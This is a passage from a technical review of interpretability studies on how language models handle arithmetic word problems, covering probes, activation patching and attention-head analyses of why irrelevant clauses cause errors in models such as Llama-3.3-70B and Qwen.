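| 2 | 35% | 8% | 4% |
| 3 | – | 12% | 5% |
| 4 | – | – | 3% |

Guessing at random among the 23 possible answers would be right about 4 per cent of the time.

Lin and colleagues explain this as a shortcut in which the model ignores the variables and chains the numbers together with the signs in front of them. For the problem above, this gives 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22, which is correct. But suppose a tester changes z = m − 11 to z = 11 − m. Because m is 11, z is still 0 and the answer is still 22, but the shortcut now gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, or 21 modulo 23. The explanation also fits the finding that the order of the equations made little difference at test time, since numbers with fixed signs have the same total in any order.

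Lin and colleagues used patching to look for the shortcut in a larger, pretrained GPT-2, because the small one was too inaccurate to analyse. When an equation added a variable or subtracted a number from a variable, only patches over the numbers and the output position affected the answer. Patches over the variable's name affected it only when the equation subtracted the variable. The model appeared to use variables' values only when they were subtracted.

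This evidence shows the shortcut only in cases where it works, not what happens in a failed run. The larger model must have been doing more than chaining numbers. With the equations in order, it solved 97 per cent of five-step problems with three subtracted variables but only 5 per cent of those with four. Training on much more data raised the 5 per cent to 47 per cent.

The error still looks procedural. The calculation uses every number and the formulas state every relation, so the model has no irrelevant information to filter out. The patching also suggests that the larger model distinguished subtracted variables from the others but could not reliably carry their values through several steps. Probing the hidden states on failed runs could test this further. If they represented z as 11 + m, the model would have misread the relation, which would make this a recognition error.

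Ye and colleagues also shuffled their sentences, yet their models were highly accurate. Writing out the steps probably helped, but their models also trained on an unlimited supply of new problems, whereas Lin and colleagues used about 850,000.

Large models from 2024 showed the same weakness when they answered directly. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 30 per cent when two variables were subtracted. It did better on nine-step problems in which no variables were subtracted. These results are consistent with the shortcut, but the evidence from these models is only behavioural.

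### Running totals in pretrained models

Some large models can add a long list of numbers without writing any steps. One explanation is that they keep a running total. For 13 + 24 + 41, the hidden state at the second plus sign would then contain 37. *States Hidden in Hidden States* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) looked for such intermediate values in models with no special training on this task.

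Chen and colleagues trained probes on Qwen-72B, an open model from Alibaba, to pick the running total from ten possibilities. In the later layers, the best accuracy was 100 per cent at the second plus sign, then 99, 74 and 62 per cent at the next three, and 37 per cent at the final equals sign, which is still above chance. They suggest that the loss of this information contributes to wrong answers. If so, it would be a procedure failure, because the numbers and operations are all explicit.

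In the first ten layers, by contrast, accuracy started at 92 per cent and fell only to 75. When the model was told to ignore the formula and answer "apple", accuracy stayed just as high at the one point tested in these layers, but dropped in the later layers. So the early layers seem to do the addition even when the task doesn't call for it.

To test whether the model uses these states, Chen and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to the first number but let them attend to the plus sign immediately after it. The model kept some of its accuracy, so it could use information stored at an operator. But there is nothing to add yet at the first plus sign, so that information may have been a copy of the first number. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model uses a running total.

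### When the probe does the work

Most of the probes in that study had a hidden layer, which makes them more powerful than a linear classifier. In some of the later layers of the model, a simple probe could recover almost nothing, while the larger probe became more accurate. Chen and colleagues infer that the model had switched to a more complex way of encoding the total. The larger probe may instead have been doing part of the addition itself.

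Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised the comparison with scrambled labels. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. ELMo had not been trained on the random labels, so a probe could only predict them by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

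| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on tagging parts of speech and over 21 on the meaningless task. Its high score on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes.

The same check caught false positives in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026). In six models, probes for an object's colour had the right answer among their ten best guesses at least 82 per cent of the time, but there were only about eight colours to choose from, and the control probes did as well or better in every case.

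A probe can also compute a result itself from inputs copied into the hidden state, which makes it look as if the model computed that result. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) found that every word or digit varied in a question left a trace in the hidden state at the end of the prompt, even when it was irrelevant. If traces of both 13 and 24 are present, a probe may learn to add them and output 37, even though the model never added them.

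A failed probe is just as hard to interpret. Merin compared the hidden states of questions that differed only in one digit and found that the states at the end of the prompt contained information about that digit. But an ordinary probe, which sees one question at a time, identified the digit at most 52 per cent of the time, even after training on 45,000 questions.

### Readable but unused

A model may not use information even when its hidden states contain it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained only on past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help them with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these models with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, almost the same as for models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the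 models started with.

A model can use a value at one token but not at another. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts asking for the capital of the country containing a given city. The model has to work out the country but never writes its name. At the last token of the prompt, the country was readable with 92 to 100 per cent accuracy from layer 12 onwards. Yet replacing the whole hidden state at that token with one from a prompt about another country had no effect on the answer at any layer through layer 20. At the city's own token, the same replacement in earlier layers changed the answer to the other country's capital in over 80 per cent of prompts.

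Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found a similar pattern in a small model that computes six extra hidden vectors instead of writing out steps before it answers. In two-step problems, they could read the intermediate value from all six vectors. When they corrupted an input to the first step, patching the first or second vector often restored the correct answer, but patching the later ones never did. In problems with four or more steps, they could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate values.

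Ye and colleagues' results are more persuasive than a high probe score alone, because their probes tended to be wrong about the same quantities that the models handled wrongly. This suggests that the models use the information the probes detect. But the probe and the written solution might both reflect an earlier error, and only an intervention could show that changing how the model represents a quantity changes whether it computes that quantity.

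The duck problem needs the same kind of test. Suppose the model answers 8, and a probe at the end of the question classifies the five small eggs as irrelevant. This suggests a procedure failure but doesn't establish one, because the answer may depend on a different token, where the model represents the eggs as unsellable. To find out which token matters, a researcher would have to change the hidden states at each of them and see which change turns the 8 into 18.

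## Does a model work out what to calculate before it calculates?

On simple word problems, a model seems to work out what to calculate before it calculates. Cheng and colleagues found that when Llama-3 8B answers a one-step problem directly, information about the operation reaches the last token of the prompt around layer 13, the numbers follow around layer 15, and the model computes the result around layer 18. They also found that models answering directly are better at choosing a calculation than at carrying it out, and they argue that low scores can reflect weak arithmetic rather than poor reasoning. Two other teams found that models struggle more with turning the story into an equation than with the arithmetic. Most of this disagreement arises because the studies differed in whether the models could write out their steps.

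### Four versions of the same problem

To score formulation and arithmetic separately, Cheng and colleagues made four versions of each problem in the GSM8K test set.

| Version | Question | Correct answer | Skill tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes. How much does she earn? | 10 | Both |
| Arithmetic | What is 12 × (50/60)? | 10 | Arithmetic |
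| Numerical formulation | Same as the original | 12 × (50/60) | Formulation |
| Symbolic formulation | Weng earns x dollars an hour and works for y minutes. How much does she earn? | x × (y/60) | Formulation |

They tested seven Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In direct answering, the models consistently made fewer errors on the two formulation versions than on arithmetic. For four of the models, Cheng and colleagues also reported how many percentage points a chain of thought added to each score:

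| Version | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Arithmetic | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Numerical formulation | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Symbolic formulation | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

So writing out steps mainly helps with arithmetic. The gains also show how weak the arithmetic was without them. Llama-3 8B gained 64.8 points, so it can't have evaluated more than 35.2 per cent of the expressions correctly without steps, yet it wrote 45.7 per cent of the symbolic expressions correctly.

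That still leaves more than half of its symbolic expressions wrong. Qwen2.5 32B got 76.8 per cent right without a chain of thought and barely improved with one. Qwen2.5 7B made a modest gain, from 61.5 to 74.7 per cent, but this removed about a third of its formulation errors, so Cheng and colleagues understate how much a chain of thought helped some models when they describe its "limited impact".

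A model may understand a problem and still write the wrong expression for it. With a chain of thought, Llama-3 8B must have solved at least 64.8 per cent of the original problems, but it wrote only 56.7 per cent of the symbolic expressions correctly. It therefore solved some numerical problems for which it couldn't write a correct symbolic expression. Writing a whole solution as one formula may itself be difficult. Cheng and colleagues also point out that the models may have seen the original problems in training.

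The scoring may explain part of the difference between numbers and letters. A program checked the numerical expressions by evaluating them, so a model that first worked out the answer could pass with any expression of the same value. A model can't do this with letters, where GPT-4o-mini judged whether two expressions were equivalent. Its judgments matched the researchers' on 94 per cent of 120 samples.

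The pattern changed on SVAMP, a set of one-step problems that often mention quantities the answer doesn't need. In one problem, Paco has 26 salty cookies and 17 sweet ones, then eats 14 sweet and 9 salty. To find how many salty cookies are left, the solver needs only 26 − 9. Even the smallest Llama models did well on the arithmetic, often better than on formulation. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to single operations being easy. The irrelevant quantities, which GSM8K problems don't have, may also have made formulation harder.

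### Is the equation the harder part?

In *Disentangling Text and Math in Word Problems*, Calais, Franco and colleagues (2025) tested 35 models, most with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on word problems and on the same problems written as equations. They used 40 questions from GSM8K and 40 from ENEM, Brazil's main university entrance exam. GPT-4 turned each word problem into a short program and then into an equation, and the researchers checked the results.

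Average accuracy on GSM8K was 52.0 per cent for the stories and 70.5 per cent for the equations. On ENEM, the figures were 26.6 and 54.5 per cent. Solving the story also involves solving the equation, so the gaps of about 18 and 28 points estimate how much accuracy models lose in getting from the story to the equation.

One ENEM question shows what that step can involve. A child in a lift goes up seven floors, down ten, down thirteen, up nine and down four, and ends on the fifth floor. The lift stopped once at the top floor, so which floor is that? The equation version is:

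T + 7 − 10 − 13 + 9 − 4 = 5, then calculate T + 7

This gives T = 16 and a top floor of 23. The hard part is noticing that the child reaches the top on the first move, and the equations already include this fact. In a few cases, the conversion revealed even more of the solution. For example, a GSM8K question about a train that covers 360 miles in 3 hours became a pair of equations with the speed, 120, already filled in.

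Calais and colleagues also analysed which models succeeded on which questions. On ENEM, two underlying factors explained 38 per cent of the variation. One mostly matched the equation versions and the other mostly the stories. But the factors had a correlation of 0.71, so models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other.

Chung and Toshniwal (2026), in *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had the models write the equations themselves. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K solutions stripped of all explanation, in three formats. For Weng's pay, these were:

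- Numbers: 12/60 = 0.2, then 0.2 × 50 = 10
- Symbols: v0/v1 = v2, then v2 × v3 = v4
- Descriptive names: hourly rate / minutes per hour = rate per minute, then rate per minute × minutes worked = total earnings

They scored each solution twice, once by the model's own final answer and once by having a program evaluate its equations.

| Format | Model's own answer correct | Program's result correct |
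|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 67.9% | 67.6% |
| Symbols | 52.5% | 58.9% |
| Descriptive names | 66.4% | 60.5% |

If arithmetic slips had caused most of the errors, the program should have corrected many of them. It made almost no difference when the problems used numbers. It helped when they used symbols, but 41 per cent of the answers were still wrong even with flawless arithmetic. Chung and Toshniwal conclude that producing the right equations is the bottleneck.

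Two of their other results complicate this. With descriptive names, the program scored lower than the model, so the model sometimes reached the right answer when its equations did not produce it. Before any fine-tuning, the same model solved 83.2 per cent of GSM8K problems with an ordinary chain of thought, so many of the wrong equations may come from the unfamiliar format rather than from misreading the problem. Ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K also lowered its score, to 77.0 per cent, so removing the explanations accounts for about 9 points of the total loss.

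The three teams were measuring different things:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Calais and colleagues | Chung and Toshniwal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 7 models, 1B to 32B | 35 models, mostly 1.5B to 14B | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
| Written steps | With and without | Allowed in every prompt | Equations only |
| Comparison | Writing an expression against evaluating one | Solving a story against solving its equation | Model's answer against its equations' value |
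| Harder part | Arithmetic, in direct answering | Getting from story to equation | Writing the right equations |

The prompts matter most. Only some of Calais and colleagues' prompts told the models to think step by step, but even the others asked for a "Solution" with the final answer at the end. Chung and Toshniwal's equations included intermediate results, such as the 0.2 in Weng's problem, so their model also did its arithmetic one operation at a time. Cheng and colleagues' own results show that arithmetic becomes much easier when models work this way, so errors in formulation make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Calais and colleagues saw the same effect on ENEM, where step-by-step prompts helped more with the equations than with the stories.

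The results fit together fairly well. Arithmetic is the main limit when a model has to do several operations without writing anything down, and formulation matters more when it can write out its steps. The best-known NoOp tests let models write out their steps, so the second case applies to those errors.

### The operation arrives before the numbers

Separate scores for formulation and arithmetic don't show that a model goes through two stages when it produces a single number. To test whether it does, Cheng and colleagues had a language model write 1,200 templates for problems with one or two operations and generated 3,600 problems from them. The templates came in closely matched pairs. In one pair, someone finds seashells at the beach and then either finds more the next day or loses some to the tide.

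They measured how strongly the attention and MLP outputs at the last token supported different words and numbers. In Llama-3 8B, attention began to bring in words for the right operation, such as "add" or "+", at layers 13 and 14, then brought in the numbers at layers 15 and 16. From layer 18, the MLPs raised the answer's score.

Activation patching supported this order. When two problems had the same numbers but different operations, patches at the last token began to affect the answer around layer 13. When the operation was the same but the numbers differed, the effect of patching attention rose at layers 15 and 16, and patching the MLPs had the most effect at layer 18. The model may have worked out the operation earlier, while processing the words of the story, and copied it to the last token only around layer 13.

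In a further experiment, the source problem (5 + 3 = 8) and the target problem (11 − 7 = 4) differed in both operation and numbers. Cheng and colleagues copied the hidden state at the last token from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. They tracked three possible answers: 4, 8 and 18.

| Layer patched | What the copied state should contain | Effect on the answers |
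|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | No specific operation yet | 4 remains likely |
| 13–14 | Addition, without the numbers | 18 rises to its peak |
| 15–16 | Addition, with 5 and 3 arriving | 18 falls and 8 keeps rising |
| 18 | Everything needed for 5 + 3 | 8 is almost certain |

Neither problem has 18 as its answer. The model produces it because the patch at layer 14 replaces subtraction with addition before the numbers have reached the last token. In the next two layers, attention still reads 11 and 7 from the target problem, so the model adds them. The patch can't have copied a finished answer from the source run, because that run was computing 8.

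The probability of 8 also began to rise at layer 13, so the copied state may already have contained some trace of 5 and 3. This doubt is reasonable because Merin found such traces at the end of the prompt for every word or digit that was varied.

### From letters to numbers

Cheng and colleagues addressed this worry with a source problem that contained no numbers and had the answer x − y. The target problem was 5 + 3 = 8. If the copied state contains only subtraction, the model should now calculate 5 − 3 = 2. The probability of 2 rose from layer 13 and exceeded that of 8 by layer 15.

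This is stronger evidence of an abstract representation. The source problem contains no numbers or numerical answer for the patch to carry over. The next token in the source run was "x", so the state must contain more than the next token. The patch also worked almost as well when the two stories had nothing in common, which suggests that it transfers the operation rather than the wording. Multiplication and division transferred into addition problems too.

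The patch may instead make smaller answers more likely in general. Tracking wrong answers such as 1 and 3 alongside 2 would test this.

The same order appeared in two larger or newer models. In Qwen2.5 7B, the operation emerged at layers 18 to 20 and the calculation began at layer 22 or 23. In Qwen2.5 14B, the operation emerged at layers 29 to 32 and the calculation began at layer 36.

### Reading a result too late

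In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that models given bare sums seem to recognise an arithmetic task in early layers but produce the correct result only near the end. They gave GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 44 layers, prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =" and applied the logit lens after every attention and MLP step.

Number tokens became much more likely around layer 9, but until about layer 35 they had little relation to the correct result. For sums with numbers up to 520, the correct result then rose in rank and became highly probable only in the last layer. When all the numbers were below 100, it appeared as early as layer 26 and usually ranked first by layer 34.

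Predicting numbers in early layers is weak evidence that the model has recognised the task. GPT-2 XL, which got at most 8 per cent of the sums right, predicted numbers from its first layer. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that it can't have understood the task by then. A prompt full of numbers may be enough to make a model predict more numbers.

The lens can also misrepresent the order of a model's steps. In GPT-NeoX-20B, it showed the numbers around layer 21 on average and the plus sign only at layer 37, which would put the numbers before the operation. But when the researchers replaced the attention output at layer 14 with one from the matching subtraction problem, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30 per cent, so the model was already using the operator more than 20 layers before the lens showed it. The order that Cheng and colleagues found is more convincing because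 they used patching as well as reading the layers.

When Baeumel and colleagues then tried sums with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 − 48, accuracy fell to 12 per cent or less. In 62 per cent of these problems, at most one of the three numbers ever ranked first in the lens, and the researchers suggest that the model failed because too little of the input reached the last token. This is possible, but the lens also often showed only one number in sums with two numbers, and the model still solved most of those.

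Findings about how models solve simple equations may not apply to word problems. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden states for the two kinds of problem form separate clusters at every layer.

### What this leaves unexplained

Cheng and colleagues suggest that models may do worse on altered problems mainly because of arithmetic errors, citing the work of Shi and Mirzadeh as examples. This is plausible for problems with larger numbers, but it doesn't fit the kiwi problem, where the models answered 185 instead of 190. They subtracted 5 from 190 correctly, but they shouldn't have subtracted at all.

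Their internal evidence can't explain that error either. In the one-step problems, every number belongs in the calculation, so the model only has to choose an operation. The kiwi and duck problems also require it to leave a number out. Finding a state that means "subtract" in a one-step problem doesn't show how the model decides whether to include the five small eggs.

The experiments also covered answers given in a single pass through the layers. A model that writes out its solution might plan all the operations while reading the question, or choose each one when it reaches that step. The finding that the operation appears before the numbers in a one-step problem is compatible with both.

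Models may solve even two-step problems differently from one-step problems. Llama-3 8B solved only 16.5 per cent of the two-operation problems directly, so Cheng and colleagues analysed these problems only in the Qwen models. Merin studied problems that ask for a, such as b = 2 + 3, a = 7 − b. If a model worked out b first and then carried its value forward, changing the hidden states after b's equation should change the model's answer for a.

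Merin replaced the whole state, in every layer, at all five tokens between that equation and the token before the answer. Among problems that the model had answered correctly, this produced the predicted change in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of pairs. Making the same replacement at the token of one of the original numbers did so in 88 to 90 per cent. So the model wasn't passing on the result of the first step by itself, unlike the small models that Lin and colleagues trained on equations in order. (Merin doesn't rule out that it had begun to form the final answer early.)

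Qu and Gomes criticise the two-stage account on similar grounds, pointing out that its evidence comes from synthetic problems, direct answering and successful runs. They look for their own four stages in longer problems with written solutions, including some where a NoOp clause led the model to the wrong answer.

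## At which stage does an irrelevant clause spoil a word problem?

According to Qu and Gomes, an irrelevant clause spoils a word problem at the planning stage, which they place between layers 22 and 36 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80. Their study links perturbation testing and internal analysis unusually closely, because the altered problems that lower the model's accuracy also supply the hidden states for patching. They show fairly convincingly that the model picks up the clause's harmful effect in those layers, but it is much less certain that the mistake begins there.

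### Five versions of each problem

Qu and Gomes wrote their own NoOp problems. For each GSM-Symbolic template, Claude Opus 4.7 suggested three clauses, and the researchers chose one that left the answer unchanged but was hard to dismiss. A program then filled in the names and numbers. Choosing by hand should have kept out most of the ambiguous clauses that affected the 2026 rerun of the NoOp test, but the researchers checked only a sample of the finished problems.

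They also wrote two kinds of neutral filler as controls, one with the same number as the NoOp clause and one with a word such as "some" in place of the number. Another version, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, adds a clause that requires one more calculation. The table shows how each version might look for the duck problem, with Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on 5,000 problems of each kind.

| Version | Added to the duck problem | Chain of thought | Direct answering |
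|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing | 95.0% | 24.1% |
| Digit-free filler | Some of the eggs have speckles | 94.1% | 23.7% |
| Digit-matched filler | Five of the eggs have speckles | 89.8% | 17.4% |
| NoOp | Five of the eggs are smaller than average | 78.0% | 14.0% |
| One extra step | She also gives five eggs to a neighbour | 91.2% | 6.8% |

When the model used a chain of thought, extra words alone lowered its accuracy by about 1 point, and a neutral sentence containing a number lowered it by 5. The NoOp clause lowered it by 17, so about 12 points of the drop depend on what the clause seems to require. The NoOp clause also reduced accuracy far more than a clause that did require another calculation.

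In direct answering, by contrast, the neutral number accounts for 6.7 of the 10.1 points lost when the NoOp clause is added. That would fit a model that uses stray numbers more or less regardless of the meaning of the sentence they appear in.

### Four stages and the evidence for each

Qu and Gomes propose four stages, rather than the two Cheng and colleagues described: schema abstraction, operation planning, operand binding (filling in the numbers) and computation. To look for these stages, they recorded the hidden state at every layer, at the token just before the answer, for the 1,200 base problems that the model solved by direct answering.

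They first measured how similar these states were across problems, using the angle between the vectors. Problems from one template share a structure but have different names and numbers. At layers 22 and 36, states from different templates became less alike, while states from the same template stayed as similar as before. The model was separating kinds of problem but not yet their numbers. States from the same template began to diverge only at layer 40.

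Probes on the same states, tested on templates held out from training, suggested what was changing. Patching gave more detail on two of the stages.

| Stage | Ends at layer | Similarity | Probes | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | 22 | Templates diverge | Names from the story fall from 78% to 53%, about chance | Not used |
| Operation planning | 36 | Templates diverge again | No clear change | Supports it |
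| Operand binding | 40 | Problems within a template diverge | Numbers rise from chance to 77% | Supports it |
| Computation | 80 | Everything diverges | Final answer rises from chance to 93% | Not used |

The probes don't show the planning stage. Qu and Gomes explain that a probe needs a single correct label to predict, and a problem can have several correct plans. For example, a model could plan Janet's income as (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 or as 16 × 2 − 3 × 2 − 4 × 2.

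The agreement between methods is more informative at layers 22 and 40 than at layer 80, the last layer, where the answer has to appear. The agreement at the two earlier layers also held up on SVAMP, where names irrelevant to the calculation fell from 71 to 51 per cent at layer 22 and numbers rose to 71 per cent at layer 40.

SVAMP also makes the boundary between the first two stages less clear. Its problems mostly need a single operation, so knowing the operator is nearly the same as having the plan. A probe could already identify the operators with 90 per cent accuracy at layer 22, where planning is supposed to begin, and with 98 per cent at layer 36. The model may not use that information so early, but at least on simple problems, much of the plan seems to be present by the end of schema abstraction.

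Qu and Gomes repeated the probes with a chain of thought, reading the state just before the model wrote its first step. Probe accuracy for names from the story fell at layer 22 here too, though only from 78 to 68 per cent, and recovered at layer 40, presumably because the model uses the names in its written solution. Accuracy for numbers and the final answer stayed close to chance throughout. So when the model can write out its steps, it seems to process the numbers as it writes.

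### Patching in an extra operation

To find the planning stage, Qu and Gomes compared problems that need one extra step with base problems padded to the same length. In the padded version of the duck problem, the eggs are speckled and the answer is 18. In the version with the extra step, Janet gives five eggs to a neighbour and the answer is 8. They used 3,763 pairs in which the model solved both problems.

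In the first test, they ran the longer problem and, at one layer, replaced the hidden states for the whole question with those from the padded problem. The model then wrote its own solution. An effect of 1 means that the longer problem's correct answer, 8, became as unlikely as it is when nobody gives any eggs away. The effect stayed at 1.00 until layer 22 and fell to 0.21 by layer 36.

In the second test, Qu and Gomes gave the model a finished solution to the padded problem, "16 − 3 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18", which leaves out a step that the longer problem needs. At the solution's last token, they replaced the hidden state with the one from the padded run and checked whether the model would then move on to its final answer. The effect was 0.08 at layer 30 and 0.88 at layer 36. Patching the attention output alone had its largest effect in the same layers.

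So by layer 36, the state at that token contains enough information to determine whether the solution looks complete. This is less than a full operation plan, since the state could encode that something is missing without encoding what.

The extra clause usually contains a number, which the padding lacks, so these pairs differ in more than the operation. But numbers seem to move at later layers. When Qu and Gomes patched between problems from the same template, which differ only in their numbers, the effect was still 0.62 at layer 39 and dropped to 0.26 at layer 40. In direct answering, the effect of the state just before the answer rose from 0.12 to 0.48 between the same two layers. Attention also moved the numbers, as its output alone had an effect of 0.32 at layer 40 and none immediately afterwards.

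### From a solved filler problem to a failed NoOp problem

Qu and Gomes used the same method to diagnose NoOp errors. They found 346 pairs, from 25 templates, in which the model solved the version with digit-matched filler but failed the NoOp version. In the duck problem, for example, the model would answer 18 when five eggs have speckles and 8 when five are small. One layer at a time, they copied the hidden states for the whole question from the solved run into the failed one. The model then wrote its own solution, and they measured the log-probability of the correct answer.

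The effect was 1.00, a full recovery, up to layer 22 but fell to 0.10 by layer 36. Qu and Gomes conclude that the clause corrupts the operation plan. They argue that a schema error would have appeared at or before layer 22, and a mix-up over numbers at layer 40.

This conclusion goes further than the curve does. After a patch at layer 30, every token that the model writes still reads the original question states in the first 30 layers, and reads the patched ones only from layer 31. The effect therefore measures how much of the decisive information the model has yet to take from the question. It will fall once the model has taken that information, whether or not anything went wrong in those layers. The other two comparisons produced the same kind of fall, although the model solved both problems in every pair:

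| Difference between the two questions | Did either run fail? | Effect before the fall | Effect after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra operation | No | 1.00, up to layer 22 | 0.21 at layer 36 |
| Different numbers | No | 0.62 at layer 39 | 0.26 at layer 40 |
| NoOp clause or neutral filler | Yes, the NoOp run | 1.00, up to layer 22 | 0.10 at layer 36 |

In plain arithmetic, this transfer can be brief. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B sums such as 42 + 20 + 15. For roughly the first half of the model's 32 layers, they replaced each token's hidden state with an average over many other sums, so that it carried no information about the rest of the problem. They then let the last token attend to the others in only two layers, around layers 15 and 16, and blocked it from doing so afterwards. The model still solved 99.5 per cent of the sums it normally solved.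 In this stripped-down model, patching the other tokens after those two layers would have no effect, even though most of the calculation would still remain to be done.

The high effect before layer 22 is also ambiguous. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a state patched in from a successful run includes the results of all the earlier layers in that run. Suppose that by layer 10 the model has encoded the small eggs as unsellable in the hidden states over the clause. Overwriting those states at layer 20 would remove the misreading and restore the answer. So a successful rescue at layer 20 doesn't show that the first 20 layers handled the clause correctly. Such an early misreading would be a recognition failure, but it would produce the same curve as a planning failure.

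The harmful difference leaves the question in the same layers as a difference in operations, and before the layer where numbers move. The digit-matched test alone couldn't show that it leaves before numbers move, because both versions contain the number five. But Qu and Gomes repeated the test with the digit-free filler, using 305 pairs, and the effect again fell between layers 22 and 36. If the error came from copying the five at layer 40, removing the number at layer 37 or 38 should still have prevented it.

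In direct answering, they also patched the single state just before the answer. The effect rose from almost nothing at layer 22 to 0.52 at layer 36, so about half of the difference between the failed run and the solved one had reached that position by the end of the planning stage. The rest must have arrived later, which fits poorly with their description of the answer as locked in by layer 36.

### Scoring the heads that attend to the clause

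Qu and Gomes next looked for the attention heads involved, starting from the place where the written solution first goes wrong. Suppose the model writes "16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs are left. Then subtract the 5 small eggs." In the problem, the number 5 appears only in the irrelevant clause, so the second sentence is where the solution first uses that clause. The target is that sentence's first token, "Then". Each head's score measures how much its attention to the clause makes the model more or less likely to begin this sentence.

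It is a version of direct logit attribution restricted to one source of information:

score of head h = Σ over clause tokens p of α(r, p) · w(p, t)

Here t is the target token and r is the position just before it. The weight α(r, p) is the head's attention from r to clause token p. The second factor, w(p, t), is how much the head would add to the score of t if it attended only to p. It is the dot product of the head's output for p with the unembedding vector of t.

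With invented numbers, two heads attending to "five" and "small" might work out like this:

| | Attention to "five" | Effect on "Then" | Attention to "small" | Effect on "Then" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.2 | +0.5 | 0.1 | +0.8 | 0.10 + 0.08 = +0.18 |
| Head B | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.12 − 0.02 = −0.14 |

Head A promotes the sentence that uses the irrelevant clause, and head B suppresses it. Qu and Gomes averaged each head's score over 720 failed problems and kept every head in layers 23 to 36 that scored above 0.0001 or below −0.0001. This gave 163 promoting heads and 134 suppressing ones.

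They searched only the planning layers but scored heads across the whole model as a check. About 27 per cent of heads in the planning layers passed the threshold, compared with 5.5 per cent in earlier layers and 12.9 per cent in later ones. The heads that passed are therefore concentrated in the planning layers, but their term "compact" hardly fits a set that includes more than a quarter of the heads in those layers.

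The choice of target token is a weakness. "Then" could just as well begin a correct step, so a head that promotes it isn't necessarily promoting a mistake.

### Switching the heads off and turning them up

The score is only an attribution, so Qu and Gomes tested the heads by intervening. They multiplied each head's output by 0 or 2 throughout the solution. They used 0, which switches a head off, on 4,752 base problems that the model normally solves, and 2 on NoOp problems that it had failed. For comparison, they did the same to random heads outside layers 23 to 36.

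| Heads | Number | Solved problems still correct after ablation | Failed NoOp problems correct after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing | 134 | 47% | 51% |
| Promoting | 163 | 6% | 33% |
| Both groups | 297 | 2% | 45% |
| Random | 135 | 98% | 19% |
| Random | 297 | 98% | Not reported |

Ablating these heads has a large effect, but the test used problems with no irrelevant clause. The result shows that the model needs the heads for ordinary word problems, and gives little evidence of how an irrelevant clause affects them.

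The random heads are also a poor match because some parts of a model matter far more for maths than others. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Most layers made little difference, but removing a critical one, such as layer 15 or 18 in Llama or layer 23 in Qwen, cut accuracy on maths problems by 60 to 80 per cent. Heads within a layer can differ just as much. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed heads one by one from layer 35 of Qwen3-8B. Removing most heads barely changed the GSM8K score, but a few each lowered it by about 60 points.

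If Llama-3.3-70B is similar, ablating almost any large group of heads in its critical layers might ruin its answers, whether or not those heads attend to irrelevant clauses. Ablating random heads from layers 23 to 36 would have been a fairer control. Without that control, the experiment shows that those layers contain heads the model needs, but not that the scoring picked out the right ones.

Doubling the suppressing heads gives more direct evidence about the NoOp errors. The test included only failed problems, so any disturbance could correct some answers and none could make the result worse. Doubling random heads corrected 19 per cent of the problems, and doubling the suppressing heads corrected 32 points more, a substantial effect. But the test doesn't show how many solved problems the same change would spoil, so we can't tell whether overall accuracy would rise.

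Doubling the promoting heads also helped, although it should have made the model more likely to use the clause. Qu and Gomes point out that the score measures only what a head takes from the clause at one position, whereas doubling changes everything the head does throughout the solution. They warn against using the scores to decide which heads cause the failure. This warning is sensible, but it also weakens their suggestion that the promoting heads overwhelm the suppressing ones. A better test would double or remove only what each head takes from the clause. The doubling results support only the weaker claim that changing attention in the planning layers can repair many NoOp errors.

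### What kind of error does ablation cause?

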